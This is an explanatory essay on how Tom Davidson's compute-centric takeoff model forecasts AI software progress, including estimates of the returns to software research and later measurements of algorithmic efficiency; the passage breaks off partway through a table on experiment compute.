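# How the compute-centric AI takeoff model forecasts software progress

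## What the model forecasts and where software research enters

The Full Takeoff Model is a computer simulation of how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) might go from being able to do a fifth of the world's mental work to all of it. Tom Davidson (2023) set out the reasoning and chose the inputs in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. A partner organisation wrote the code, ran the simulations and built a website where anyone can change the inputs, as Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes. Davidson had a draft by March 2023, when he gave a talk that GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, lists as *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The published report is dated 27 June 2023.

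The model forecasts takeoff time, the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. The median simulation gives about three years, while Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports 3.6.

Davidson defines several of the terms in that question in the full text, the *Takeoff speeds report*. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. A plumber's job therefore includes cognitive tasks, such as diagnosing a fault and planning the repair. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, so "20% of tasks" means tasks that accounted for a fifth of that pay. With world output at about $100 trillion a year and half of it going to labour, AI at the 20% mark could add roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson admits that starting at 20%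 is fairly arbitrary. A few one-off successes such as driving might be enough to reach 5%, while at 50% the world might already look very different.

AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from doing the engineering and rearranging their workflows so that AI could take it on, and could finish this work within a year if they made it a priority. They need not actually do so, because the forecast concerns what AI could do. Regulation or caution might delay AI's economic effect for years.

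Performing a task also differs from automating it. If an AI system can do half of all cognitive tasks but the world has only enough computing power to run one copy, it cannot automate those tasks, because one copy cannot replace all the people doing them. In this framework, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Full automation requires enough AGI-level output to replace the people doing all of those tasks.

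### Effective compute

The model builds on an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, usually known as Bio Anchors, which used comparisons with biological brains and trends in machine learning to estimate how much computation it would take to train AGI. Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Since a FLOP achieves more with better algorithms, Cotra fixed the algorithms at their 2020 level. The estimate is therefore of how many FLOP experts would have needed to train AGI if, in 2020, they had suddenly received a vast amount of computing power and, in Davidson's version, two to five years to experiment with it and design the training run.

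Any later training run converts into the same unit, the 2020-FLOP, through a product of three factors:

**effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent**

If a developer spends $100 million on hardware that delivers 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the training run uses 10²⁵ physical FLOP. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since 2020, the run counts as 10²⁶ 2020-FLOP, and the model treats it the same as a run that uses ten times as many physical FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

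Because the factors multiply, their instantaneous growth rates add. A quantity growing at an instantaneous rate g grows by a factor of e^g in a year, so a rate of 40% means a factor of e^0.4 = 1.49, or a 49% rise. The *Takeoff speeds report* works through a case in which spending grows at 30% and the other two factors at 40% each. These rates sum to 110%, which triples effective compute every year and raises it a millionfold in about 13 years. Ordinary annual percentages don't add in this way. The three yearly rises are 35%, 49% and 49%, which sum to 133%, but the product rises by 200%.

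The *Takeoff speeds report* is inconsistent about how fast the largest training run's share of the world's computing power will grow after a certain point, so anyone copying its figures should check them. Davidson writes that the share will grow about threefold a year and gives the growth rate as 72%, but on his own convention 72% is a doubling and tripling would be 110%. The report gives about 75% in the summary of its investment chapter and 110% where it derives the figure.

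In Cotra's projections, all three factors initially grow at about 28% a year, doubling every two and a half years. Together they grow at 84% a year, or a little over a third of an order of magnitude (a factor of ten). Software efficiency improves at a pace fixed in advance until it reaches a maximum. Software research enters Davidson's model because he replaced that fixed pace with a relation between research and results, so that more researchers, or AI systems doing their work, produce faster progress.

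### The distance to cover and the moment investment changes

In the best-guess setting, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks once the largest training run reaches 10³² 2020-FLOP, and all of them at 10³⁶. The ratio between the two is the effective FLOP gap, here four orders of magnitude. Davidson set the upper figure one order of magnitude above Cotra's median of 10³⁵ because he expects AGI to be slightly harder than the target Cotra was estimating. For comparison, he put the largest training run known in July 2022 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

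The evidence for the size of the gap between the 20% mark and AGI is thin, and Davidson considers anything from about one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took roughly 300 times as much training as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might close the gap, which suggests five orders of magnitude. Comparisons with human brains suggest a smaller gap. Studies of brain size and IQ suggest about five extra IQ points for a brain 10% larger. Extrapolated "heroically", as Davidson puts it, this gives 120 points for a brain ten times larger. An AI model ten times larger might need a hundred times the training, which suggests a gap of two orders of magnitude. But that comparison puts intelligence on a single scale, and machines' abilities are very uneven. Calculators, for example, can multiply long numbers that most people cannot. If the first fifth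 of tasks suits AI especially well, the gap could be large. It could also be small, because firms may find it so awkward to automate part of a job that AI becomes useful for most jobs only shortly before it can do all of them.

The gap affects software progress as well as the length of takeoff. If the AGI requirement is held at 10³⁶, a wider gap means that AI needs a smaller training run to do a useful part of research, so it reaches that point earlier. It then has longer to speed up the research that leads to AGI. A wider gap therefore makes takeoff slower but AGI arrive earlier.

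The last setting is wake-up, the point at which investors and governments grasp what AI is worth. Davidson places it when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year by the same calculation as before. Human labour in software research grows at about 20% a year before wake-up and 25% after. In hardware research, the growth rate rises much more sharply, from about 4% to 17%. The share of the world's computing power used to run AI systems that do software research also climbs quickly after wake-up, to a cap of around 20%.

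A single switch is a crude way to represent thousands of investment decisions, and Davidson himself calls these assumptions "hacky". The crudeness matters less for the human researchers in the software forecast, because their number was already growing almost as fast before the switch as he expects it to grow afterwards. However, the switch makes a large difference to the computing power that goes to AI researchers.

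### One time step of the simulation

The simulation advances in short steps and repeats the same calculation in each:

1. Multiply software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. Read off which tasks AI can perform. At 10³² 2020-FLOP the answer is 20% and at 10³⁶ it is 100%, with interpolation in between. Research tasks have slightly lower requirements than the rest of the economy, so by the time AI could automate 20% of economic tasks it may already have automated, say, 40% of research tasks.
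3. Check whether there is enough computing power to run AI in place of the people who do those tasks.
4. Divide people, capital and effective compute between producing goods and services, hardware research and software research.
5. Work out the results: how much the economy produces, how much better chips become and how much more efficient algorithms become. Update the three factors and return to the first step.

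*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* puts three production functions at the model's core, one for each of the three activities in step 4. These formulas calculate output from labour, capital and computing power. The output of one step determines the capital, computing power and automation available in the next.

Step 3 is rarely the constraint in the best-guess case. By Davidson's estimates, a world able to train AGI at 10³⁶ 2020-FLOP would have enough hardware to run roughly ten trillion copies. If AGI needs far less training, the world would reach it with far less hardware, and the number of copies can become the constraint.

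Doubling software efficiency has two effects in this loop. It doubles the effective size of the largest training run, which may allow AI to perform new tasks. It also doubles the amount of AI labour that existing chips can supply, and some of that labour goes back into software research. Better chip designs have similar effects but take longer to arrive, because manufacturers may need to upgrade or build factories to produce them. The model includes this delay for hardware, whereas better algorithms can be used immediately on chips already installed.

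AI labour and human investment multiply each other. If firms double the human input to research while automation doubles what each unit of input achieves, total research input rises fourfold. Davidson places one limit on this, because software researchers also need physical computation to test their ideas, and no number of AI researchers can fully replace that computation.

With AI assistance switched off, Davidson expects human investment to raise software efficiency by about 31% a year after wake-up, a figure that depends on his estimate of the returns to research. Once the largest training run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips, effective compute grows by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 92%, and software supplies a third of that growth. With AI assistance switched on, software's share can grow, because software research can benefit from extra AI labour without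 new factories.

### What "software" covers and leaves out

In this model, software means ideas and algorithms for AI, and it improves only by getting the same result from less computation. A single number, software efficiency, covers gains from new network architectures, better training methods and better ways of choosing a network's size. If researchers can train a system to a given level with half the FLOP that 2020 algorithms would have needed, software efficiency is 2.

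This measure rests on the strong assumption that some amount of computation, however large, would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. If those algorithms would have stopped improving short of AGI at any scale, the computation saved by a method that overcame the obstacle would have no finite value, and the measure would be undefined for the advance that matters most. Davidson therefore assumes that AGI arrives through improving and scaling the existing approach to machine learning, and leaves out the discovery of a new paradigm. He also assumes that capabilities rise smoothly with research effort. As a check on this, he estimates about a 6% chance of a substantial jump around human level, defined as more than ten years of progress at the previous rate arriving at once.

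The model has no separate variable for data or for training environments, the simulated settings in which an AI system can practise a task. Davidson lists this as one of the model's main limitations and does not claim to know which way it biases the result. Takeoff will be slower than the simulation suggests if good data takes a long time to collect, and could be faster if developers can expand the supply quickly. He does note that the supply of high-quality data, unlike computing power, was not doubling every one to three years.

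The software number also only partly captures some performance gains. A developer can let a trained AI model work longer on each problem, for instance by generating a hundred solutions and choosing the best. In one OpenAI result on mathematics problems, this helped as much as making the AI model thirty times larger. The takeoff model handles this separately, by letting extra computation at the time of use make up for a smaller training run, up to a limit.

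Later modellers kept the same basic structure. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also assumes that computing power and algorithmic improvement determine which tasks AI can do, and presents this as the standard view of automation in the AI community. That is stronger evidence that the assumption is convenient than that it is true.

Measuring software progress by the computation it saves lets a forecaster express every past advance as a ratio, the computation a task used to need divided by the computation it needs now. A series of these ratios gives a growth rate. The forecaster can compare that rate with the growth of research spending over the same years and estimate how much progress a given increase in research has produced, much as economists do for crop yields or computer chips. Projecting software progress then requires an estimate of future research and a judgement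 about whether the past relation will hold, but the forecaster doesn't have to guess which discoveries lie ahead, in what order they will come or what each will make possible.

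## Estimating the returns to software research

The model forecasts software efficiency from research input using a parameter called the software returns, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input means all the relevant research up to a given date. Doubling it makes algorithms twice as efficient if r is 1, four times as efficient if r is 2, and about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

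As a formula, software efficiency is proportional to cumulative input raised to the power r, which gives a simple rule for growth rates:

**growth rate of software efficiency = r × growth rate of cumulative research input**

Davidson calculated r by dividing the first growth rate by the second, using figures for roughly 2012 to 2020. He warned that the software data, especially the data on output, was much less certain than his computer chip data.

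### The 2023 calculation

The input figures come from a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu. He counted the distinct researchers who published in three subfields of machine learning and multiplied each country's share by the average salary of scientists there. Davidson then adjusted the figures for inflation. On this measure, research input grew by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in natural language processing and 42% in graphs, the subfield that deals with data about networks.

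For the output, Davidson used *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020). The paper measures how much computation it took in different years to train a network to the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 network that recognises objects in photographs. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, AlexNet's five best guesses include the right label 79.1% of the time. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet could reach that score with 44 times less training computation. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the same work, reports that the computation needed halved every 16 months.

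A halving every 16 months is equivalent to an instantaneous growth rate of 52% a year (ln 2, or 0.693, divided by 1.33 years). *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) reports the same pace as 68% a year, which is the total increase over a year. Using 68% in the formula with an instantaneous input rate would make r about 30% too high.

Davidson divided the 52% by the 20% for computer vision. The exact answer is 2.6, and he works with "~2.5".

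His text describes the OpenAI result as a fall in "runtime compute", the computation needed to run a finished network, but the 44-fold figure is for training. The error makes little difference, because Hernandez and Brown found similar trends in a smaller analysis of runtime compute. Efficiency doubled every 15 months at AlexNet's level of accuracy and every 13 months at that of ResNet-50, a later and better network.

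The 44-fold figure is less certain than it looks. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for lowering the newer networks' learning rate during training, and this small change often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold. Over seven years, a twofold change in the total gain changes the estimated annual growth rate by 10 percentage points and r by about 0.5.

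### Why Davidson halved the result

Davidson then cut r from 2.5 to 1.25, following Cotra, who in Bio Anchors replaced the 16-month doubling time with one of two to three years. Cotra argued that researchers working on ImageNet get strong feedback because they can score every idea against a fixed test. She expected researchers to be less efficient at reducing the compute needed for something nobody has ever done. Davidson adds that AGI may depend on average progress across AI, while people tend to measure progress in the areas where it is fastest.

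There are also good arguments that software for AGI is improving faster than software for image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found faster gains in other areas. In translation between English and French, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less training computation, which means the computation required halved every six months. AlphaZero matched its predecessor at the board game Go one year later with eight times less computation, although that was one company's work over a short period. Davidson notes that some algorithmic advances improve efficiency more on large training runs than on small ones, so the computation needed to train AGI may be falling faster than the computation needed to train an ImageNet classifier.

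Hernandez and Brown's measurement also starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the work that made AlexNet possible. They guess that just enlarging DQN, an older game-playing system, might have taken a thousand times more computation to reach the level of AlphaGo, the first program to beat top professionals at Go. On this view, the largest savings in computation come before anyone achieves a capability, and the measured trend probably understates progress at the frontier.

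Cotra and the OpenAI researchers both start from the fact that nobody has yet built the target system, but they adjust in opposite directions. Direct measurement can't settle which adjustment is right, because nobody runs the old method at the enormous scale it would have needed. Hernandez and Brown also concede that their techniques might bring only small gains on certain reasoning tasks, which supports Cotra's adjustment. The halving is a judgement, and a forecaster could reasonably leave it out. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, another forecasting tool, makes this adjustment a separate input, a "domain transfer multiplier" that converts the pace of progress in computer vision into a pace for more general systems. Davidson's halving would correspond to a value of 0.5.

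His simulations draw r from a range of 0.8 to 5, which includes the original 2.5. Going back to 2.5 would bring AGI forward by about three years and shorten takeoff.

### From r to a forecast

Davidson would be surprised if input growth after wake-up fell below 15% or exceeded 40% a year. Multiplying his central estimate of 25% by an r of 1.25 gives the forecast that software efficiency will grow 31% a year, doubling every 2.2 years. Doubling would take three and a half years if r were 0.8, and less than seven months if r were 5.

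Before wake-up, with input growing at 20%, the same halved r gives a growth rate of 25% and a doubling time of 2.8 years. But in the summary of his report, Davidson writes that software is "already doubling roughly once per year", and uses this to argue that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year. Doubling once a year is a growth rate of 69%, which is well above 25% and somewhat above the 52% measured on ImageNet. A figure taken from the report may therefore describe either progress on existing benchmarks or Davidson's slower estimate for AGI.

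### How errors in the inputs carry through

Davidson's choice of the 20% figure matters a great deal. With the ImageNet pace held at 52%, the three subfields give:

| Input growth taken from | Annual rate | r | r after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 20% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Natural language processing | 36% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Graphs | 42% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The last two halved values are below Davidson's sampled range. They are also poor estimates, because they divide progress in image classifiers by the growth of language research. If language research grew faster than vision research, it may well have produced faster progress too, and the numerator should be that progress.

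The halved figure has a milder form of the same problem. One of Davidson's reasons for halving is that AGI depends on the average pace across AI, but he still divides by the input growth of computer vision alone. The average of the three input rates is about 33%. Half the ImageNet pace is 26%, and dividing that by 33% gives an r of 0.8.

Counting authors can overstate the growth in research input, because the number of people named on papers can rise much faster than the number of full-time researchers, for instance if more students and occasional collaborators publish. Weighting by national salaries doesn't correct for this, and Davidson points out that newcomers within each country are probably young. He suspects that true input grew more slowly than the table shows, which would mean a higher r, since the same progress would have come from less growth in input.

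The formula also uses growth in cumulative input, while the 20% is growth in annual input. The two are equal only if annual input has been growing at a constant rate for a long time. Suppose vision research grew at 10% a year until 2012 and at 20% from then until 2020. The cumulative total would have roughly tripled over those eight years, growing at an average of 13.6% a year, and r would be 3.8 instead of 2.6. Now suppose that research before the deep-learning boom hardly helped, so the useful total in 2012 equaled only two years of work at the 2012 pace. That total would then have grown at about 30% a year, and r would be 1.7. The estimate of r therefore depends on how much old research a forecaster counts as relevant, which can't be determined by counting authors.

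Davidson expects both the author problem and the cumulative problem to make measured input growth too high. He doesn't raise r to allow for them, although his estimate of 1.25 includes a large downward adjustment for output.

Some of these errors cancel in a forecast of human research alone. If past input growth was 42% instead of 20%, r is about half as large, but a forecaster who expects input to grow a quarter faster than before would project input growth of 52% instead of 25%. Multiplying input growth by r still gives software growth of a little over 30%. Davidson relies on this when he anchors his projection to the 20% he used to estimate r. The errors no longer cancel once AI systems add research labour on a scale with no precedent in the data. If AI systems multiplied cumulative input by ten, software efficiency would rise fourfold with an r of 0.6, 18-fold with 1.25 and more than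 300-fold with 2.5.

### Later measurements of the pace

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) have since measured progress in language models, which are closer to the systems the forecast concerns. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they collected results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text. A model's prediction error falls as it gains parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and training text. The researchers fitted an equation in which each parameter and each word of text counts for more each year, and used the data to estimate how fast this effect grew. They found that the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from text, and excludes later refinements.

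An eight-month halving time is equivalent to a growth rate of 104% a year. Dividing by the 36% input growth in language research gives an r of 2.9, close to the 2.6 for vision. The much lower 1.4 in the table came from mixing two fields. The match is still approximate because the input series stops in 2020 and the confidence interval for the output alone puts r anywhere from 1.7 to 4.6. The vision estimate is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu's own statistical estimate for image recognition is a halving every nine months, which would raise r for vision to 4.6.

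Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the measurement to recent systems. New models soon score too high on any single benchmark to be told apart, so they placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one capability scale. They then used families of Llama models, which Meta trained at several sizes with the same recipe, to find how much capability extra computation adds on its own. On average, multiplying training computation by e, about 2.7, added 0.168 points. Frontier models were gaining about 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra computation could explain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives a continuous growth rate of 177% a year, so the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

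The sixfold figure depends heavily on the 0.168. The first two Llama generations suggest a fall of four- to fivefold a year. Llama 3.1 suggests twentyfold, because its larger versions gained less from extra computation and the method attributes the remaining improvement to software. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Including statistical uncertainty, the full range is 1 to 50. The central estimate was ninefold when they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models.

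The highest of these estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with the least training computation. It estimates that the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

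Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the value is between twofold and fiftyfold. This estimate covers all of training, including the later phase in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in computation per year | Growth rate | Doubling time |
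|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 52% | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5× | 92% | 9 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models, pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 104% | 8 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Many benchmarks, mostly pre-training | 6× | about 180% | 5 months |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all of training | 10× | 230% | 4 months |
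| MIRI | Matching existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 277–409% | 2–3 months |

Every rate in the table is higher than the 31% that Davidson projects for the years after wake-up. The halving explains part of the difference, but half the rate for language models up to 2023 is still 52%.

### Why the estimates differ and what they imply for r

Estimates differ partly because studies set different performance thresholds. An early model with extra computation can pass an easy threshold, which makes the improvement from later algorithms look smaller. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the OpenAI method can give rates of progress that differ by a factor of about ten depending on the threshold. Hernandez and Brown were concerned about this and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy and every 17 months at ResNet-50's, but two thresholds on one task are weak evidence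 that the choice of threshold doesn't matter.

Fitting a line through only a few models can also give badly wrong estimates. Epoch AI's review cites GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly five times less training computation. Extended over a year, this difference implies a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million. Statistical models avoid this problem but rely on assumptions. The 2024 language study assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given date. The review reports Parker Whitfill's objection that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the study's estimate.

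MIRI's estimate is high partly because it measures how quickly developers catch up to existing capabilities. The first developer to reach a capability has to find out how, while later ones can copy the method or use distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities for 3% of its training computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train the large model, which DistilBERT needed to learn from. Distillation doesn't help a developer train the first AGI, because there is no AGI to learn from. A government can use the rate of catching up to estimate how soon other developers could match a dangerous system, but a faster rate shouldn't raise the r that Davidson uses for the distance to AGI.

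Using the estimates for frontier models to calculate r also requires a measure of research input over the same years. If software efficiency now grows at about 180% a year, research input growth of 72% would give an r of 2.5. Input growth of 20% would give an r of 9, which is hard to believe. Investment in AI research has risen so much since 2020 that the old author counts can't be used to estimate current input growth. Faster progress may mean that each unit of research achieves more, or that laboratories are doing far more research.

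Epoch AI expects that replacing a rate of threefold a year with tenfold would raise estimates of r "several-fold". But r is defined as a ratio of growth rates, and the continuous growth rate is 110% for threefold a year and 230% for tenfold. Estimates of r would therefore roughly double, and only if the estimate of input growth stayed the same. The review acknowledges that progress may have sped up in recent years, in which case the newer rate shouldn't be combined with older input data.

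Better training data further complicates the measurement of input. Progress of tenfold a year would amount to about a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet their designs have much in common. Better data probably explains most of the difference, according to the review. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and artificially generated text, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Davidson's measure of input, the number of authors weighted by salary, doesn't include that spending. If the spending grew faster than the number of researchers, total input grew faster than Davidson's measure of it, and r is lower than calculated.

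### Gains that depend on the scale of training

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the progress all these calculations attribute to research may come from larger training runs. They compared modern transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network for processing text. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. When the benefit of an advance grows with computation in this way, larger training runs raise measured software efficiency even if nobody invents anything new.

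The combined advantage of modern methods exceeds 20,000-fold when extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP. Most of it comes from the move from LSTMs to transformers and from a new balance between model size and amount of training text, known as Chinchilla after the DeepMind model that introduced it. The total is equivalent to a 2.23-fold gain each year over the period, near the lower end of the language-model estimates.

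This would lower r without changing the measured pace at all. Suppose software efficiency grows for two reasons:

**growth rate of software efficiency = r × growth rate of research input + s × growth rate of training computation**

Here s measures how strongly the value of existing algorithms rises with scale. In the LSTM comparison, thirty times more computation made the transformer's advantage about four times larger, so s is about 0.4. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold yearly growth in the computation behind notable models, a rate of 141%. Multiplied by 0.4, that rate explains 56 of the 104 percentage points of yearly progress in language models. Research would account for the remaining 48, and dividing 48 by the 36% growth in inputs gives an r of 1.3 instead of 2.9.

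The result is very close to Davidson's 1.25 only by coincidence. The calculation applies an exponent from one pair of designs to the whole field and does not count the invention of the transformer as part of researchers' contribution. The experiments also used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figures for 10²³ are extrapolations across five orders of magnitude.

Earlier data can neither confirm nor rule out the effect. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried equations in which the benefit of scale changes over time, and these fitted almost as well as the version they chose. Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that software gains are equal at every scale and say they lack the data to test this. Some evidence suggests that scale is not the whole explanation. Epoch AI observes in its review that capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain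 by better data than by scale. In another Epoch AI comparison, gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, did far better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although both used the same amount of training computation. This amounts to a gain of two- to fivefold a year with scale held fixed.

The distinction may matter little at first for Davidson's central forecast, because he expects training runs to keep growing, so the second term would keep contributing. It matters much more if AI systems speed up research while the stock of chips stays the same. The second term then falls towards zero, and a forecast based on an r that included its contribution would overestimate the progress from the extra research.

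## Checking the returns against other kinds of software

The model's r of 1.25 comes from one field, image recognition, over about eight years. Programmers have also improved chess engines, logic solvers and scheduling software, in some cases for decades, and the records show how much efficiency those fields gained from a doubling of research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for five kinds of software and finds that Davidson's method of dividing one average growth rate by another can overstate r by a factor of three.

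### The equation behind r

They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for productivity in a whole economy:

**growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ**

Here A is software efficiency, I is research input per year, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same team makes progress half as fast once software is four times as efficient. λ is the parallelisation penalty. If λ is 0.4, doubling the number of people working at the same time raises the pace of progress by 32%, not 100%.

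r equals λ divided by β. To see why, suppose input and efficiency have both grown at constant rates for a long time. More input raises the pace of progress each year by λ times the growth rate of input, while greater difficulty lowers it by β times the growth rate of efficiency. The pace stays constant only if these cancel, so efficiency must be growing λ/β times as fast as input. Dividing the growth rates therefore gives the right r, provided that growth has settled into this steady state.

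If the pace is still changing, the ratio can be badly wrong. Davidson's ratio for image recognition is 2.6, with input growing at 20%. If efficiency growth averaged 52% over seven years but slowed from 60% to 44%, the equation gives an r of about 2.1 with a λ of 1, and 1.5 with a λ of 0.3. If growth sped up from 44% to 60% instead, r is 3.3 with a λ of 1, and about 10 with a λ of 0.3. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a study reports only the total gain, and a drift of this size is easy to miss in six or seven noisy yearly figures.

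Since θ, β and λ are unknown, fitting the equation requires at least four measurements of efficiency and a record of research input over the same period. Random variation in progress raises the number of measurements needed. When Erdil and colleagues have enough data, they look for the parameter values that make the observed series most likely, allowing for progress that comes partly in sudden jumps.

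Even a long series may not contain enough information to estimate β and λ individually if input and efficiency both rise smoothly. In the US economy between 1948 and 2014, for example, the correlation between productivity and the number of researchers was 0.974, so the 67 yearly observations contain about as much information about each parameter as three independent ones would. The ratio between them, r, is easier to estimate. It is about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06. But this estimate assumes that adding researchers speeds up progress at all. The data are consistent with a λ of zero, and without that assumption the uncertainty about r has no limit.

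### Chess engines

The best software data comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers measure each version's strength in Elo points, the rating scale for chess players, and know how many points the engine gains from a faster computer. Erdil and colleagues treated a gain of about 99 points as equivalent to doubling the computation, which gave them 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. As research input, they used the number of tests completed daily on Fishtest, the platform where contributors try out proposed changes to the engine.

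Stockfish's efficiency grew at 55% a year and testing at 23%, so dividing the rates gives an r of 2.4. The fitted equation gives 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The two estimates differ because dividing the rates assumes a steady state, and Stockfish was not in one. At those average growth rates, the fitted β of 0.476 and λ of 0.392 imply that increasing difficulty was reducing the growth rate of efficiency by about 26% a year, while extra testing was raising it by only 9%. If testing kept growing at 23%, efficiency growth would eventually settle at about 19% a year, but the equation implies that getting most of the way there would take over a decade, about as long as the whole record.

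Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts more weight on this estimate than on those for other fields. Unlike the productivity data, the Stockfish data gives statistically significant evidence that input affects progress (p = 0.004), though the evidence is still modest. Contributors may run more tests when they expect large gains, which would bias the estimate in an unknown direction.

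The chess estimate also uses the number of tests as its input, and every test uses computing time. It therefore measures the return on experiments at least as much as the return on people's ideas. Anyone who multiplies it by growth in the number of researchers assumes that testing grows at the same pace.

### Fields with one measured growth rate

For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They used Bayesian estimation, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. Their starting range was very wide, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5. In all four fields, they measured input by the number of different authors who had published on the subject, according to OpenAlex, a database of research papers. The results are medians with 90% intervals:

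- In computer vision, the training computation needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022. The estimate of r is 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42).
- In reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns by trial and error, the amount of practice needed halved every 11 months from 2015 to 2019. r is 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67).
- SAT solvers, which search for a way to make a logical formula true, doubled in efficiency every two years from 1997 to 2018. r is 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90).
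- Linear programming software, which finds the best solution to problems such as allocating a limited budget, became nine times as efficient from 1998 to 2018. r is 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10).

The figure for SAT solvers is the highest and the least well supported. It relies on a study that found algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Epoch's researchers applied the usual two-year doubling time for hardware to the algorithms.

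All four medians are fairly close to the simple ratios of growth rates, which are 1.45, 1.66, 4.17 and 1.51 in the same order. A single average can't reveal the kind of slowdown that made the ratio for Stockfish three times too high. If the solvers also improved fastest in their early years, their true r is lower than these medians.

The ratio of 1.45 for computer vision is close to Davidson's 1.25, but the two estimates use very different data. With efficiency growing at 92% a year, the computer vision ratio implies that the number of authors grew at about 64%, against Davidson's 20%. The difference is probably due to which papers each source counts. Erdil and colleagues included only papers that OpenAlex labels as both computer vision and deep learning, and few people worked on that combination in 2012. They warn that narrow counts often grow much faster than broad ones when a field is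 new, but one data point isn't enough to tell which count is better.

The paper has no estimate for language models. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have since estimated returns of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09. These figures appear in a comparison of published estimates in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). However, Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

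### When computing power grows alongside researchers

Counting only authors or staff attributes all progress to people, although the computing power they use to test ideas has also grown quickly. If some of the progress came from more or larger experiments, the ratio overstates what extra researchers would achieve by themselves.

A simple way to include both inputs is to multiply them:

**research input = researchers^α × experiment compute^(1−α)**

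α is the share of researchers and 1 − α is the share of experiment compute. Suppose software efficiency grows at 25% a year and the number of researchers at 20%, as in Davidson's model before wake-up. Dividing gives an r of 1.25. Now suppose that experiment compute also grew at 20% and that its share is one half. Combined input still grew at 20%, so doubling both researchers and compute would double efficiency 1.25 times. Doubling only the researchers would do half as much, which makes r 0.63.

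If compute grew faster than the number of researchers, r falls further. With compute growth of 40% and a share of one half, combined input grew at 30%. Dividing 25% by 30% and then halving the result gives 0.42. The table shows r for researchers alone under other shares:

| Compute's share of research input | Compute grew at 20% | Compute grew at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 1.25 |
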